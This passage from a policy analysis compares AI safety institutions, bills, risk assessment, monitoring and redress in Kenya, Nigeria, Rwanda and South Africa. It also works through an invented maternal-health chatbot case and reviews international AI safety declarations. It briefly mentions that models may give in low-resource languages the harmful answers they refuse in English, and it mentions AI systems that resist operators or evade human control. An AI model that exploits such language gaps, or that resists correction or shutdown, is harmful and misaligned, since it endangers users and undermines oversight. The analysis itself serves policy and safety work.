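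Kenya's strategy describes the country's regulation of AI as "fragmented" (p. 55), with several bodies working independently and producing inconsistent results. It proposes a harmonised national policy, but it also adds the institute, the Data Governance Office and two task forces, one for data and one for cyber threats. Without a rule about who leads, these additions could make the fragmentation worse.

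### How the strategy ranks regulators

A table on page 50 of the Kenyan strategy rates eight groups by their interest in the strategy and their influence over it. The regulators among them include the data protection commissioner, the standards bureau, the ombudsman, the central bank and the committee that coordinates work on cybercrime. The government rates the regulators low on interest and high on influence, and marks them "Keep informed". Developers, researchers and investors score high on both and "must be involved".

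The rating is less strange than it looks, because the government defines "interest" on page 52 as a group's right to expect the strategy to address its needs. A low score therefore means that the government thought regulators had little right to expect this, not that regulators are indifferent to AI.

That is still a poor start for a plan that relies on regulators to handle standards, complaints and data. The standards bureau, for example, might need engineers who can test a language model. A regulator involved in the drafting could have asked for money to hire them, while one that only received updates would learn later that the plan didn't include any. The National Assembly has the same rating as the regulators, although Parliament would have to pass any law giving the institute power to inspect companies.

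Regulators were somewhat better represented in practice than in the table. One of the 24 members of the strategy's working group came from the standards bureau (p. 85), and the text on page 52 includes regulators among the groups to prioritise. But the working group had no member from the data protection commissioner's office, while Microsoft had one and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, had two.

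### Kenya's AI bill

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, tried to create an AI regulator for Kenya through legislation. Her bill was published on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Pressure had also come from the courts. iAfrica reported that on 6 February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

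The bill would have created an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The president would choose the commissioner with Parliament's approval, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. The commissioner could inspect AI systems, summon people, obtain records after giving notice, classify systems by risk and issue enforcement notices. The strategy includes none of these powers. In the Kisumu chatbot case, the commissioner could have examined the software itself, whether or not anyone had misused personal data.

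Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, describes two more bodies that would have worked alongside the commissioner: an AI Authority to set industry standards and run sandboxes, and an Advisory Committee on emerging risks and trends. The ICT ministry and the data protection commissioner's office would have had seats on the committee, which might have reduced conflicts between them. The law firm Oraro & Company Advocates, in its commentary *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, credits the commissioner's office with centralising expertise and accountability. A separate standards authority would have undone part of that benefit, because the people writing standards and the people inspecting companies would have worked in different organisations.

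The bill's penalties were its most contentious part. Companies would have faced fines of up to Sh5 million (about $39,000) or a share of their annual turnover, and people who committed offences such as making harmful deepfakes would have faced up to two years in prison. By mid-October 2026 the Senate's ICT committee had rejected the bill because it found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry.

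Ngugi considers the concern reasonable, because most of Kenya's AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money. But he points out that the rejection leaves the original gap open. The committee's objections also apply much more to the penalties than to the idea of a commissioner. Senators could have kept the power to inspect and limited the strictest duties to large companies or to systems that can cause serious harm.

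The committee later gave a further reason, that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that it had advised the Senate on these grounds not to proceed. The bill is therefore close to failure, though a committee's recommendation is not a vote of the whole Senate. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a website that tracks Kenya's parliament, lists the bill at the second reading stage with no recorded vote.

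Waiting for a policy fits the order set out in the strategy. On pages 78 and 79 the government plans a national AI policy, "soft" regulation and sandboxes, and then an AI act "as AI matures in Kenya". Nyamu's bill would have gone straight to an act. The government's order would let officials learn from the sandboxes before they fixed duties in law. But the government sets no date or test for "matures", and Kenyans already use mature AI systems built elsewhere.

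### What Kenya had by December 2026

Everything else now depends on the national AI policy, which was still a draft under consultation in July. In September, Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the country as moving towards a policy. The committee's advice in December to wait for the policy implies that it was still not final.

The government's approach is also somewhat circular. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the government was building its AI policy through a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. Five months later, the senators wanted to delay the bill until the policy was finished. If the bill and the policy are each delayed until the other is finished, the data protection commissioner will remain the main regulator of AI by default.

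Kenya has made a little more progress on cyber threats. *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a government technical committee has proposed a national framework for defending against AI-enabled attacks and deepfakes. The framework would cover the same subject as the strategy's planned task force on AI-specific threats, but not a system that caused harm without an attacker.

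### Whether the Sh152 billion includes safety

The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of carrying out the strategy at Sh152 billion, or about $1.18 billion, and reports that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. The article gives no breakdown of the cost. It also lists six pillars, while the strategy has seven themes, and leaves out governance, the theme that contains the safety institute. The omission may be only a slip, but either way the figure is not evidence that Kenya has set aside money for safety.

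One per cent of the total, spread over five years, would be about Sh300 million ($2.4 million) a year. That could pay for a team of testers, but not for the computing power that the largest laboratories use.

The government is more specific about funding for developers. It plans an innovation fund for AI and other new technologies, which would draw on the National Research Fund and give grants for AI development (p. 80). The government could let the institute apply to the fund, but the fund's stated purpose is to support AI development, so a team that tested other people's models might not qualify.

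Funding could also come from abroad. The Standard mentions a $1 billion programme from the United Arab Emirates for AI projects in African countries. Michael Michie, who runs the company EverseTech, wants Kenya to use it for computing power, cloud capacity and AI in public services. He also advises the government to insist on local capability, local control where needed and benefits for the local economy. He does not list safety testing, but local computing power would help testers as well as start-ups.

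### South Africa's 2024 framework

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies issued South Africa's framework and was responsible for turning it into a policy. Because the framework is only an outline, any power to inspect a company or stop a system would have to come from a later law or an existing regulator.

The draft policy built on the framework and on submissions about it, according to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The department expected to finish the policy by March 2027, the end of the 2026/2027 financial year. Sector strategies and supporting regulations would follow from 2027/2028. Even if the department had kept to this schedule, the first new rules would have come more than two and a half years after the framework.

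South Africa's existing laws cover some of the gap. The Information Regulator enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act, which limits fully automated decisions about people. Someone refused a loan by a lender's software could use that law. If a factory's AI controller caused a chemical leak, the neighbours would have to rely on safety and environmental laws, and the officials who enforce them may never have examined an AI system.

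### The bodies in South Africa's draft policy

In South Africa's draft policy of April 2026, the department proposed an AI Safety Institute, a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an Ombudsperson. The proposal set out institutions more fully than the single line in the Kenyan strategy and went well beyond the principles of the 2024 framework.

Bodies with these names usually do different jobs. A safety institute tests systems, a commission often coordinates policy, an ethics board advises, and an ombudsperson takes complaints. Suppose a hospital in Durban used software that sent seriously ill patients to the back of the queue. Under this division of work, a patient's family would complain to the ombudsperson, who could ask the institute to test the software. The ethics board might advise on when hospitals should let software rank patients, and the commission would raise the matter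 with the health department.

In that example, nobody has the job of stopping the software. Testing, advice and complaints can all show that a system is dangerous, but someone must be able to order the hospital to switch it off. The commission would be the most likely to have that power, but we can't tell from its title whether it would. It could resemble South Africa's Competition Commission, which investigates companies and can take them before a tribunal, or the country's National Planning Commission, which gives advice.

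The safety institute would also need a clear process for turning its findings into decisions. If it found that a popular model would help a user break into a bank, reporting this to the commission would matter only if the commission had to respond. Britain and other countries have kept their institutes separate from regulators, partly so that companies will cooperate with the testers, but this works best when a regulator is ready to use the results.

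### The withdrawal of the draft

South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft policy on 25 March 2026, and the department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April. Michalsons, a law firm, says the draft is about 86 pages long. The public had until 10 June to comment.

The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist, the technology site ITWeb reports. Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) reports that at least six of the 67 cited sources were invented. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on X that he was withdrawing the draft, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), withdrew the draft "in its entirety".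 Malatsi signed the notice on 4 June, and it appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, after the comment period had ended.

Malatsi said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, a report from the government's news agency, SAnews. According to the news site IT-Online, he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he called this proof that people must closely supervise the use of AI.

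The invented references make it hard to know which parts of the draft rested on evidence, though they do not show that the four proposed bodies were a bad idea. A reader who doubted the case for a safety institute could not be sure that the studies behind it were real, and the department would have had to defend its sources before arguing for the institute.

Acts Online's *Cabinet Approves Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) reported on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that the department could rework the text. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the presidency, said the redraft should set robust national standards for the ethical use of AI. Her emphasis on ethics leaves open whether the safety institute will return. Michalsons describes the country as in a "holding pattern". The firm's page also has a forecast of draft rules on AI with an unacceptable risk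 by late 2026, but this probably reflects the old timetable.

No replacement had appeared by July 2026, and it is uncertain when one will. The 2024 framework is therefore still the government's main statement on AI. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suggests that the withdrawal could be an opportunity. It could be one if the department uses the time to decide which body can order a dangerous system to be stopped.

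| Proposal | Origin | Latest known standing |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: AI risk and safety institute | Strategy, p. 78 | Proposal; no firm evidence that it has opened |
| Kenya: national AI policy | Strategy, p. 78 | Draft in July 2026; still awaited in December |
| Kenya: AI Commissioner, AI Authority and Advisory Committee | AI Bill, 2026 | Senate committee advised against the bill; no recorded vote |
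| Kenya: framework on AI-enabled cyber threats | Government technical committee | Proposal, December 2026 |
| South Africa: AI Safety Institute, National AI Commission, AI Ethics Board and Ombudsperson | Draft policy, April 2026 | Lapsed with the draft; Cabinet backed a redraft in June 2026 |

### Overlapping mandates

Both governments risk giving several bodies the same job. In Kenya, the safety institute, the standards bureau and, under Nyamu's bill, the AI Authority could all have written safety standards, so a company selling diagnostic software might have faced three sets of them. Complaints could have gone to the AI Commissioner, the ombudsman or the data protection commissioner, depending on how the complainant described the problem.

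South Africa would have had a similar difficulty with complaints. It already has a Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, and the Information Regulator. If a municipality's software had cut off a family's water by mistake and exposed their personal details, the new Ombudsperson would have been the third office with a reason to take the case.

Some overlap is useful, because a second regulator can act when the first is slow or too close to the industry. But it only helps people who know where to complain. The simplest remedy would be a single office that receives every complaint about AI and passes it on under a published rule about who decides it. Kenya could give this job to its ombudsman without creating a new institution, though Parliament might have to extend the ombudsman's mandate to private companies.

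### Staff and expertise

Kenya's government describes a severe shortage of people who can design and train advanced models (p. 55). More than 40,000 Kenyans have had some training in AI (p. 45), but many of the country's AI workers have entry-level jobs such as labelling data. Testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities takes different skills, because testers need to know both how the model works and how, for example, a criminal would attack a mobile-money system. The institute would compete for such people with the international companies that run laboratories in Nairobi.

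Kenya would not need many specialists at first. A team of ten could test the few models that most Kenyans use, and universities could lend researchers for particular projects. South Africa would have found it harder to staff four new bodies, since they would all have needed specialists at about the same time. The department could have started with the safety institute and let existing regulators use its findings.

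South Africa's draft passed through the department and Cabinet before journalists noticed that some of its sources did not exist. Checking a reference takes minutes, while testing a model for dangerous behaviour can take weeks, so a department that missed the invented references might also struggle to test models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the failure was in routine procedure and is not evidence about the country's AI researchers. But it does suggest that a safety institute should publish its methods so that outsiders can catch its mistakes too.

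### Access to models built abroad

How much an institute can learn about the most capable foreign models depends on its access. Testers with an ordinary account can question a finished product. With the developer's help, they can also study a model before release or test it with some of its safeguards switched off. Testing it with those safeguards off shows what a determined attacker might get from the model.

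The Kenyan strategy is not designed for the second kind of access. The government expects its risk and safety frameworks to ensure that "Kenya develops trustworthy AI systems" (p. 67), so they focus on local products. Its planned partnerships with global technology companies cover knowledge transfer, infrastructure and the fight against disinformation (p. 71), but not early access for testers.

Nyamu's bill would have gone further, because it would have let the commissioner demand records. But a developer in California with no office in Kenya could have ignored the demand, and a $39,000 fine would hardly deter a company worth billions. The alternative penalty, a share of turnover, would have been a stronger deterrent if a Kenyan court could have collected it.

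Kenya has some influence over these companies. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have committed to a $1 billion digital programme there (p. 54), and the government could ask for safety information as part of such deals. But the companies also have influence over Kenya. People interviewed for the strategy already thought large technology companies had too much power in the country (p. 45), and a government that wants a data centre may not press its investor hard about safety. Companies can also leave, as Microsoft did when it shut its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi in October 2026.

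South Africa's institute would have faced the same limits. Its best option would have been voluntary agreements with developers, perhaps sought jointly with institutes in other countries that developers would find harder to refuse.

Either country could do useful work without such an agreement. A model that refuses in English to explain how to make a poison might answer the same question in Swahili or isiZulu, because developers tend to test less in languages with fewer users online. An institute in Nairobi or Pretoria could check this with ordinary accounts and a few native speakers, and report any failures to the developer and the public.

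## How the texts would assess and control risks

A test that reveals a model's dangerous answers in Swahili protects people only if someone has a procedure for acting on the result. Governments use four kinds of procedure. They sort AI systems by how much harm they could cause, check the riskier ones before use, monitor them afterwards, and remedy the harm that still occurs. The texts from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa include all four kinds, but most of these procedures were still plans in December 2026. The checks that are already binding come mainly from data protection laws and central banks.

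| Function | Tool | Where it appears | Whom it would bind | Latest known standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | National AI Risk Management Framework | Nigerian draft, p. 42 | Not specified | Planned; kept in the final strategy |
| Sort | Four risk tiers | South African draft policy, p. 3 | Depended on later regulations | Lapsed |
| Check | Conformity assessment and safety audits | Kenyan strategy, p. 78 | Not specified | Planned |
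| Check | Ethical impact assessment | Kenyan strategy, p. 81 | Public bodies | Planned |
| Check | Ethics assessment framework | Nigerian draft, p. 40 | Not specified | Planned; kept in the final strategy |
| Check | Guidelines for buying AI | Rwandan policy, p. 15 | Public buyers | Planned |
| Check and watch | Ethical guidelines | Rwandan policy, p. 18 | Nobody | Published |
| Watch | Human oversight of critical decisions | South African framework, p. 11 | Nobody yet | Principle only |
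| Repair | Complaints mechanism | Kenyan strategy, p. 81 | Not specified | Planned |
| Repair | AI Insurance Superfund | South African draft policy, p. 26 | Not specified on that page | Lapsed |

### Nigeria's framework and its American model

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy describes the planned National AI Risk Management Framework in one sentence on page 42 of the draft strategy. The framework would set out protocols for identifying, assessing and reducing safety and security risks. According to the OECD, the final strategy kept the plan.

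The model for it is the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. The ministry recommends NIST's framework on page 46 of the draft, and Buza and Taha list it among the international texts behind the final strategy. It is voluntary and has four functions, which the ministry names but does not explain:

- **Govern**: an organisation decides who is responsible for its AI, how much risk it will accept and which rules its staff must follow. This function runs through the other three.
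- **Map**: staff describe what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure**: they test for those problems, with numbers where possible, before launch and afterwards.
- **Manage**: they rank the risks, decide which to reduce and which to accept, and prepare for failures, including how to switch the system off.

A lender in Ibadan could govern its loan software by making one manager responsible for it. The lender could map the risk that the software treats market traders as unreliable because their incomes vary. It would then measure how often the software rejects traders compared with salaried workers who have similar earnings, and manage any gap by sending rejected traders to a loan officer.

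The ministry's summary of NIST's framework lists only six of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It omits "safe", which NIST defines as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. NIST's advice on safety includes real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. The ministry also changes NIST's aim of managing harmful bias to "zero negative biases", which no lender or hospital could achieve. Both changes are probably slips in paraphrasing. But an official who wrote Nigeria's framework from this summary would ask whether a diagnostic tool was accurate, private and fair, and could forget to ask what would happen to patients if it failed.

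Another problem is the age of the NIST guidance that Nigeria cites. The two NIST entries in the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's final reference list are the 2023 framework and a web page about it. In July 2024, NIST published a companion document on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including that AI could help people develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A Nigerian framework that followed only the 2023 text would miss NIST's most direct treatment of large-scale misuse.

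Borrowing from NIST still has advantages, because the framework is free, fits any industry, and is familiar to many of the foreign companies that sell AI in Nigeria. But NIST wrote it for organisations that manage their own systems. A bank, for example, can "manage" a risk by switching off its own software. The framework can help a Nigerian regulator decide what to look for, but the regulator needs a law that empowers it to switch off someone else's software.

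### South Africa's risk tiers

South Africa's withdrawn draft policy sorted AI uses into four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, medium and low. In a tiered system, the rules depend on the tier. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring as an unacceptable risk and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Tiers save effort, because a regulator can ignore a film recommendation service and concentrate on software that ranks hospital patients.

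In the draft (p. 3), the department planned to publish draft rules on unacceptable risks in the 2025/26 financial year, introduce rules for high-risk uses in 2026/27 and complete the remaining measures in 2027/28. The draft appeared ten days after the first of those years had ended. *South Africa* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Bowmans, noted that the draft was not binding law. Companies would not have had to follow its risk tiers without further regulations.

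General-purpose models are hard to place in risk tiers based on use. The same model could be low risk in a homework app and high risk in an emergency ward. Its ability to help with a cyberattack would be the same in both, and a criminal would not tell a regulator what they planned to use it for. To cover this danger, a government would also have to classify models by what they can do.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) is much less specific. Its pillar on safety and security has two measures, which are to protect AI systems with cybersecurity protocols and to "develop frameworks to identify and mitigate risks associated with AI" (p. 10). The second could cover anything from biased hiring to catastrophe, and the framework gives no method, deadline or example for it.

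### Checks before use

Kenya's planned conformity assessments would check a product against a standard, such as a maximum rate of wrong diagnoses. The supplier provides evidence or sends the product to a laboratory, and if an assessor finds that the product meets the standard, it usually gets a certificate. A safety audit is broader and covers how an organisation runs a system, for example whether nurses know when to overrule it. The Government of Kenya does not specify whether a company could sell a product that had failed either check (p. 78).

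Chatbots are harder to certify than most products because their answers vary and their worst errors can be rare. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 questions, a test of 300 questions has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no dangerous answers. An assessor would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the public asked the same chatbot 100,000 questions a month, it would give about 100 dangerous answers. The supplier may also update the model after the test, so the certificate would no longer cover the version in use.

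The Kenyan government also plans a "mandatory ethical impact assessment process" for AI in the public sector (p. 81). Officials would have to work out whom a system could harm, and how, before they used it. The word "mandatory" is unusual in these texts. A government can instruct its own ministries to do this without passing a law, but the duty would not apply to private hospitals or lenders. Kenya's AI bill would also have required companies to assess risks and human rights impacts, according to Buza and Taha, but a Senate committee has advised against it.

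Nigeria's planned ethics assessment framework resembles Kenya's impact assessment but extends beyond the public sector. Assessors would examine AI projects before deployment and throughout their lives (p. 40). The ministry suggests "technical robustness and safety" as one of the framework's principles, so assessors could examine reliability as well as fairness.

Since September 2025, a binding directive under Nigeria's data protection act has also required organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, including automated decisions about people. The assessment sets out how an organisation's use of personal data could harm people and how the organisation will reduce that risk. The directive also requires organisations that use AI on personal data to build safeguards into the design and test tools in low-risk settings before deployment.

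A data assessment is narrower than an assessment of the whole system. The Nigeria Computer Society's *Ethics Regulation and Responsible AI in Nigeria* (2026), a set of conference slides, treats the two as separate subjects. A hospital could show that its chatbot stores patients' messages securely and still not know whether the chatbot's medical advice is correct.

Nigeria's clearance of federal IT purchases is also in force, but African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* warns that it cannot replace public employees who know how to test a system and can tell a plausible explanation from "a cleverly designed dashboard".

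Rwanda's government relies on guidance. A ministry official told allAfrica that the principles behind RURA's ethical guidelines include beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). A developer who accepted both principles would still need to know how many test questions to ask or what error rate is too high. The planned sector-specific versions could add that detail.

The more practical check in Rwanda's policy is the planned guidance on buying AI. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation also plans to train procurement staff to use the guidance when they evaluate AI tools (p. 15). The World Economic Forum reports that its affiliated centre in Kigali will help shape the guidance. Buying rules are a strong tool for a country without an AI law because a contract can bind a foreign supplier. A Rwandan hospital could make payment depend on test results, require notice of every model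 update and keep the right to suspend the service. However, the supplier's private customers would not get these protections unless they negotiated them themselves.

Kenya and Rwanda both plan sandboxes, which offer a smaller-scale check. South Africa's draft policy included sandboxes shared between regulators. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission recommended one for AI data in November 2025, after studying the data protection assessments of nine early-stage AI innovators. A sandbox trial of a chatbot with 500 patients could show that people misunderstand its instructions, but would probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Developers also choose whether to apply, so the most careless may not take part.

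### Monitoring systems in use

A system that passes its tests can become unreliable later, as the data it receives diverge from its training data. Monitoring means testing the system again at intervals, recording its failures and deciding in advance what level of failure would justify stopping it.

Nigeria's data protection directive comes closest to a full cycle of assessing and controlling risks. Organisations must monitor their tools after deployment and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough. But the organisation that profits from a tool is the first to judge whether its risks are low enough. Because the duty to stop comes from data protection law, a company could also argue that it doesn't cover bad advice that involved no misuse of data.

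Financial regulators have more detailed requirements. RegAlert reports that the National Bank of Rwanda's June 2026 guidelines cover model validation and continuous monitoring for drift. In June 2025 the Central Bank of Nigeria adopted standards for anti-money-laundering software that require a yearly independent check of AI models for accuracy, drift, fairness and bias. Banks and payment companies must run such software from March 2028. An independent check is better than self-assessment because the staff who chose a product may not want to find that it fails.

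South Africa's framework relies on people to catch errors. The two measures in its pillar on human control are "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person oversees critical AI decisions, and decision-making frameworks that put human judgement first (p. 11). The pillar does not mention the power to correct or shut down a system that resists its operators, so despite its title it does not address loss of control.

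The department wants human oversight "especially in Generative AI", where it is hardest to provide. If a public chatbot answered 20,000 questions a day and a nurse needed one minute to check each answer, the service would need 42 nurses checking answers for eight hours a day, and users would lose the main benefit of a chatbot, which is an immediate answer. A health department could send only the risky answers to nurses, but the software would then have to identify them. Reviewers also tend to approve what a computer recommends, particularly when it is usually right. Human oversight works better for a small number of serious decisions.

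The withdrawn draft contained stronger tools. It proposed an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems and issue certificates (p. 26). This authority would have been more likely to stop a dangerous product than the proposed commission, whose role was to coordinate. The draft also suggested "red teaming" (p. 30), in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Of the methods in the four texts, red teaming comes closest to testing for dangerous abilities, though the draft presented it as one option among several.

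### What Kenya would count as success

The Kenyan government plans to assess its safety standards by counting the policies and regulations adopted. This is easy to do, and a country without standards has to adopt some first. But by this measure, ten standards that nobody enforces would score higher than one that kept a faulty medical product off the market.

The strategy's other safety indicator, a fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI behaviour (p. 81), is closer to people's lives. The difficulty is that the number of reports depends on two things, the number of incidents and the share that people report:

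*reported incidents = actual incidents × share reported*

The figures below are invented.

| | Starting year | Safer AI, better reporting | More dangerous AI, worse reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harmful incidents | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share that people report | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 150 | 40 |

The government appears to have failed in the middle column, where harm has halved but the indicator has tripled, and to have succeeded in the last column, where harm has doubled. If the share of incidents reported rose from 5 to 30 per cent, actual incidents would have to fall by more than five-sixths before the indicator showed any progress.

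Kenya is likely to face this problem because the same row of the table includes the new complaints mechanism, which will increase the number of reports if it works. Wider use of AI would also raise the number, even if each system became safer. An official could improve the figures by making the complaint form hard to find.

The government could keep the indicator and make it more informative. It could count incidents per million uses, publish serious injuries separately from minor errors, and expect reports to rise in the first years. It could also ask a random sample of Kenyans each year whether an AI system had harmed them and whether they had reported it. Officials could then estimate the share of harms that people report, which they need to know to interpret the other figures.

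### Repairing harm

The Kenyan strategy does not specify what redress the planned complaints mechanism would offer. If software unfairly rejected someone's loan application, a new decision might be enough. A family that lost a relative because of bad medical advice would want compensation, and other patients would need someone to correct the fault.

Nigerian law already includes a right to contest automated decisions, and the country's competition and consumer law gives its regulator a basis for overseeing AI on digital platforms. The National Human Rights Commission has also set up a unit to take up AI-related harms with technology companies. None of these measures is a compensation scheme for AI. Rwanda's summary plan contains neither a complaints procedure nor a compensation scheme, so people there would depend on the courts and existing regulators.

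South Africa's draft policy had the most unusual proposal, an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people and organisations harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. If a hospital's software missed a tumour, for example, the hospital might blame the supplier, the supplier might blame the company behind the underlying model, and that company might blame the hospital's data. The patient could spend years in court before anyone paid. The fund could compensate the patient before the dispute over liability was settled.

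The department modelled the idea on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* calls "embattled". A fuel levy pays for that fund, so people who drive more contribute more. AI has no obvious equivalent of fuel. A levy on local companies would fall on start-ups, while the foreign developer of a free chatbot might pay nothing.

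A compensation fund can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm, since careless suppliers may expect it to pay for their mistakes. The fund could reduce this problem by recovering its costs from companies later found at fault and charging higher rates to those with poor records. It would still need investigators who could tell whether AI had caused the harm. South Africa couldn't have replaced audits with the fund, because the fund would have needed the evidence that audits produce.

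### One chatbot in four countries

Kenya's government is considering a chatbot that would give pregnant women information about pregnancy and childbirth in local languages (p. 83). The case below is invented, but a health ministry in any of the four countries could face it.

The ministry builds its chatbot on a general-purpose model from a company in California, and it passes a test of 300 questions. Two months after launch, a woman who is eight months pregnant types that she has a severe headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that is linked to high blood pressure and needs urgent care. The chatbot tells her to drink water and rest. That month, security researchers abroad show that the underlying model can break into hospital computer networks with little human help.

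| Step | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the chatbot before launch | Health ministry, under the planned impact assessment | Health ministry, under data rules; NITDA, if the purchase is large enough | Public buyers, under the planned guidelines | Health department; no AI-specific duty yet |
| Notice the bad advice | Patients and clinics, through the planned complaints route | Health ministry, which must monitor the tool | Clinics, or an AI ethics officer if one is in post | Clinics, or staff who review answers |
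| Assess it | Health ministry; later the planned safety institute | Health ministry; later the proposed regulator | Health ministry, using RURA's guidelines | Health department; the proposed safety institute has lapsed |
| Stop the chatbot | Health ministry | Health ministry | Health ministry | Health department |
| Assess the hacking ability | Planned safety institute or cyber task force | Nobody clearly responsible | National Cyber Security Authority, if it has the skills | Nobody clearly responsible |
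| Withdraw the model | Developer only | Developer only | Developer only | Developer only |

The checks before launch would probably catch privacy problems and might catch the dangerous advice. Nigeria's data rules apply because the chatbot handles health information, and the low-risk test they require could include a trial with midwives. Kenya's assessment could cover how the chatbot responds to emergencies. In all four countries, testing would catch the dangerous advice only if it included a question about headaches and blurred vision in the language the woman used. A test in English would miss an error that appeared only in Kikuyu or Hausa.

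After launch, a nurse at the woman's clinic is most likely to notice the problem. She needs to know that the advice came from the chatbot and where to report it. Kenya's complaints route would help most if it existed. Nigeria's monitoring duty could work without a complaint, because the ministry could search its records for similar conversations. In Rwanda, RURA's annual consultation might be months away, so the nurse would do better to call the health ministry. In South Africa, a rule that staff review every answer about an emergency could have stopped the message before it reached the woman.

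In every country, the health ministry can then act quickly without an AI law because it runs the chatbot. It can switch the service off, add a rule that sends women with warning signs to a clinic, and contact those who received similar advice. If a private clinic built its own chatbot on the same model, the ministry would find it harder to control. The ministry might not know about it, and only a medicines regulator or another body that already had the power could stop it. A public register of AI systems and incidents, which the African Union recommends, would help officials find such chatbots.

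The options for the woman's family would depend on the country. In Kenya, the family could complain to the ombudsman, since a public body ran the service. In Nigeria, it could complain about misuse of her data but would probably have to sue for damages for the medical harm. In Rwanda and South Africa, it would also depend mainly on the courts. South Africa's Superfund could have paid the family while the ministry and the developer disputed responsibility, which is the situation the department designed it for.

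Most of these tools would not detect the hacking ability. An impact assessment of the chatbot covers what it could do to pregnant women, so nobody filling it in has a reason to check whether the model can attack a computer network. A data protection assessment has the same limit. Conformity assessment would find the problem only if the standard included a test of hacking skills. The developer, a foreign testing institute or independent researchers would therefore probably be the first to know, as in this case.

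Switching off the chatbot would not help either, because criminals could still use the model through an ordinary account or another company's product. The developer could block suspicious users or withdraw the model. But if it had published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), copies would remain on other people's computers. A health minister could only ask the company to act and threaten to cancel the contract.

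The tools in the texts would help more after an attack than before it. Nigeria's cybercrime law, as amended in 2024, gives organisations 72 hours to report an incident, and a quick report from one hospital could help others fix the same weakness. But the report might not mention AI, because the hospital's staff would see only that someone had broken into the network.

If the researchers' warning arrived in time, officials could still protect hospitals by installing security updates, disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet and keeping paper copies of urgent patient records. Kenya's planned cyber task force could receive such warnings and pass them on. Existing cybersecurity agencies in all four countries could already do this if someone there followed the results of model tests abroad.

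## What the four governments have signed on advanced AI

Although the four national texts offer little protection against a model that can break into hospital networks, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed international statements about this kind of danger at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. South Africa endorsed neither, but in September 2026 it joined other countries in calling for advanced AI to stay under human control. None of these international statements is a treaty, so ignoring one would break no law.

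| Text | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda | South Africa | Catastrophe or loss of control | What signers undertake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Both | Cooperate on frontier risks and build risk-based policies |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Set up frameworks for frontier models and work on risk thresholds |
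| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Keep addressing risks to information and work on transparency |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Neither | Nothing specific; the initiatives are voluntary |
| Call on human control, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Yes | Loss of control | Support safety tests and study international oversight |
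| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | No | No | Shutdown mechanisms | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models |

The first four rows follow the official lists of signatories. The last two rely on news reports.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the first of these texts and the most explicit about catastrophe. Its signers see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They say this harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that they are especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

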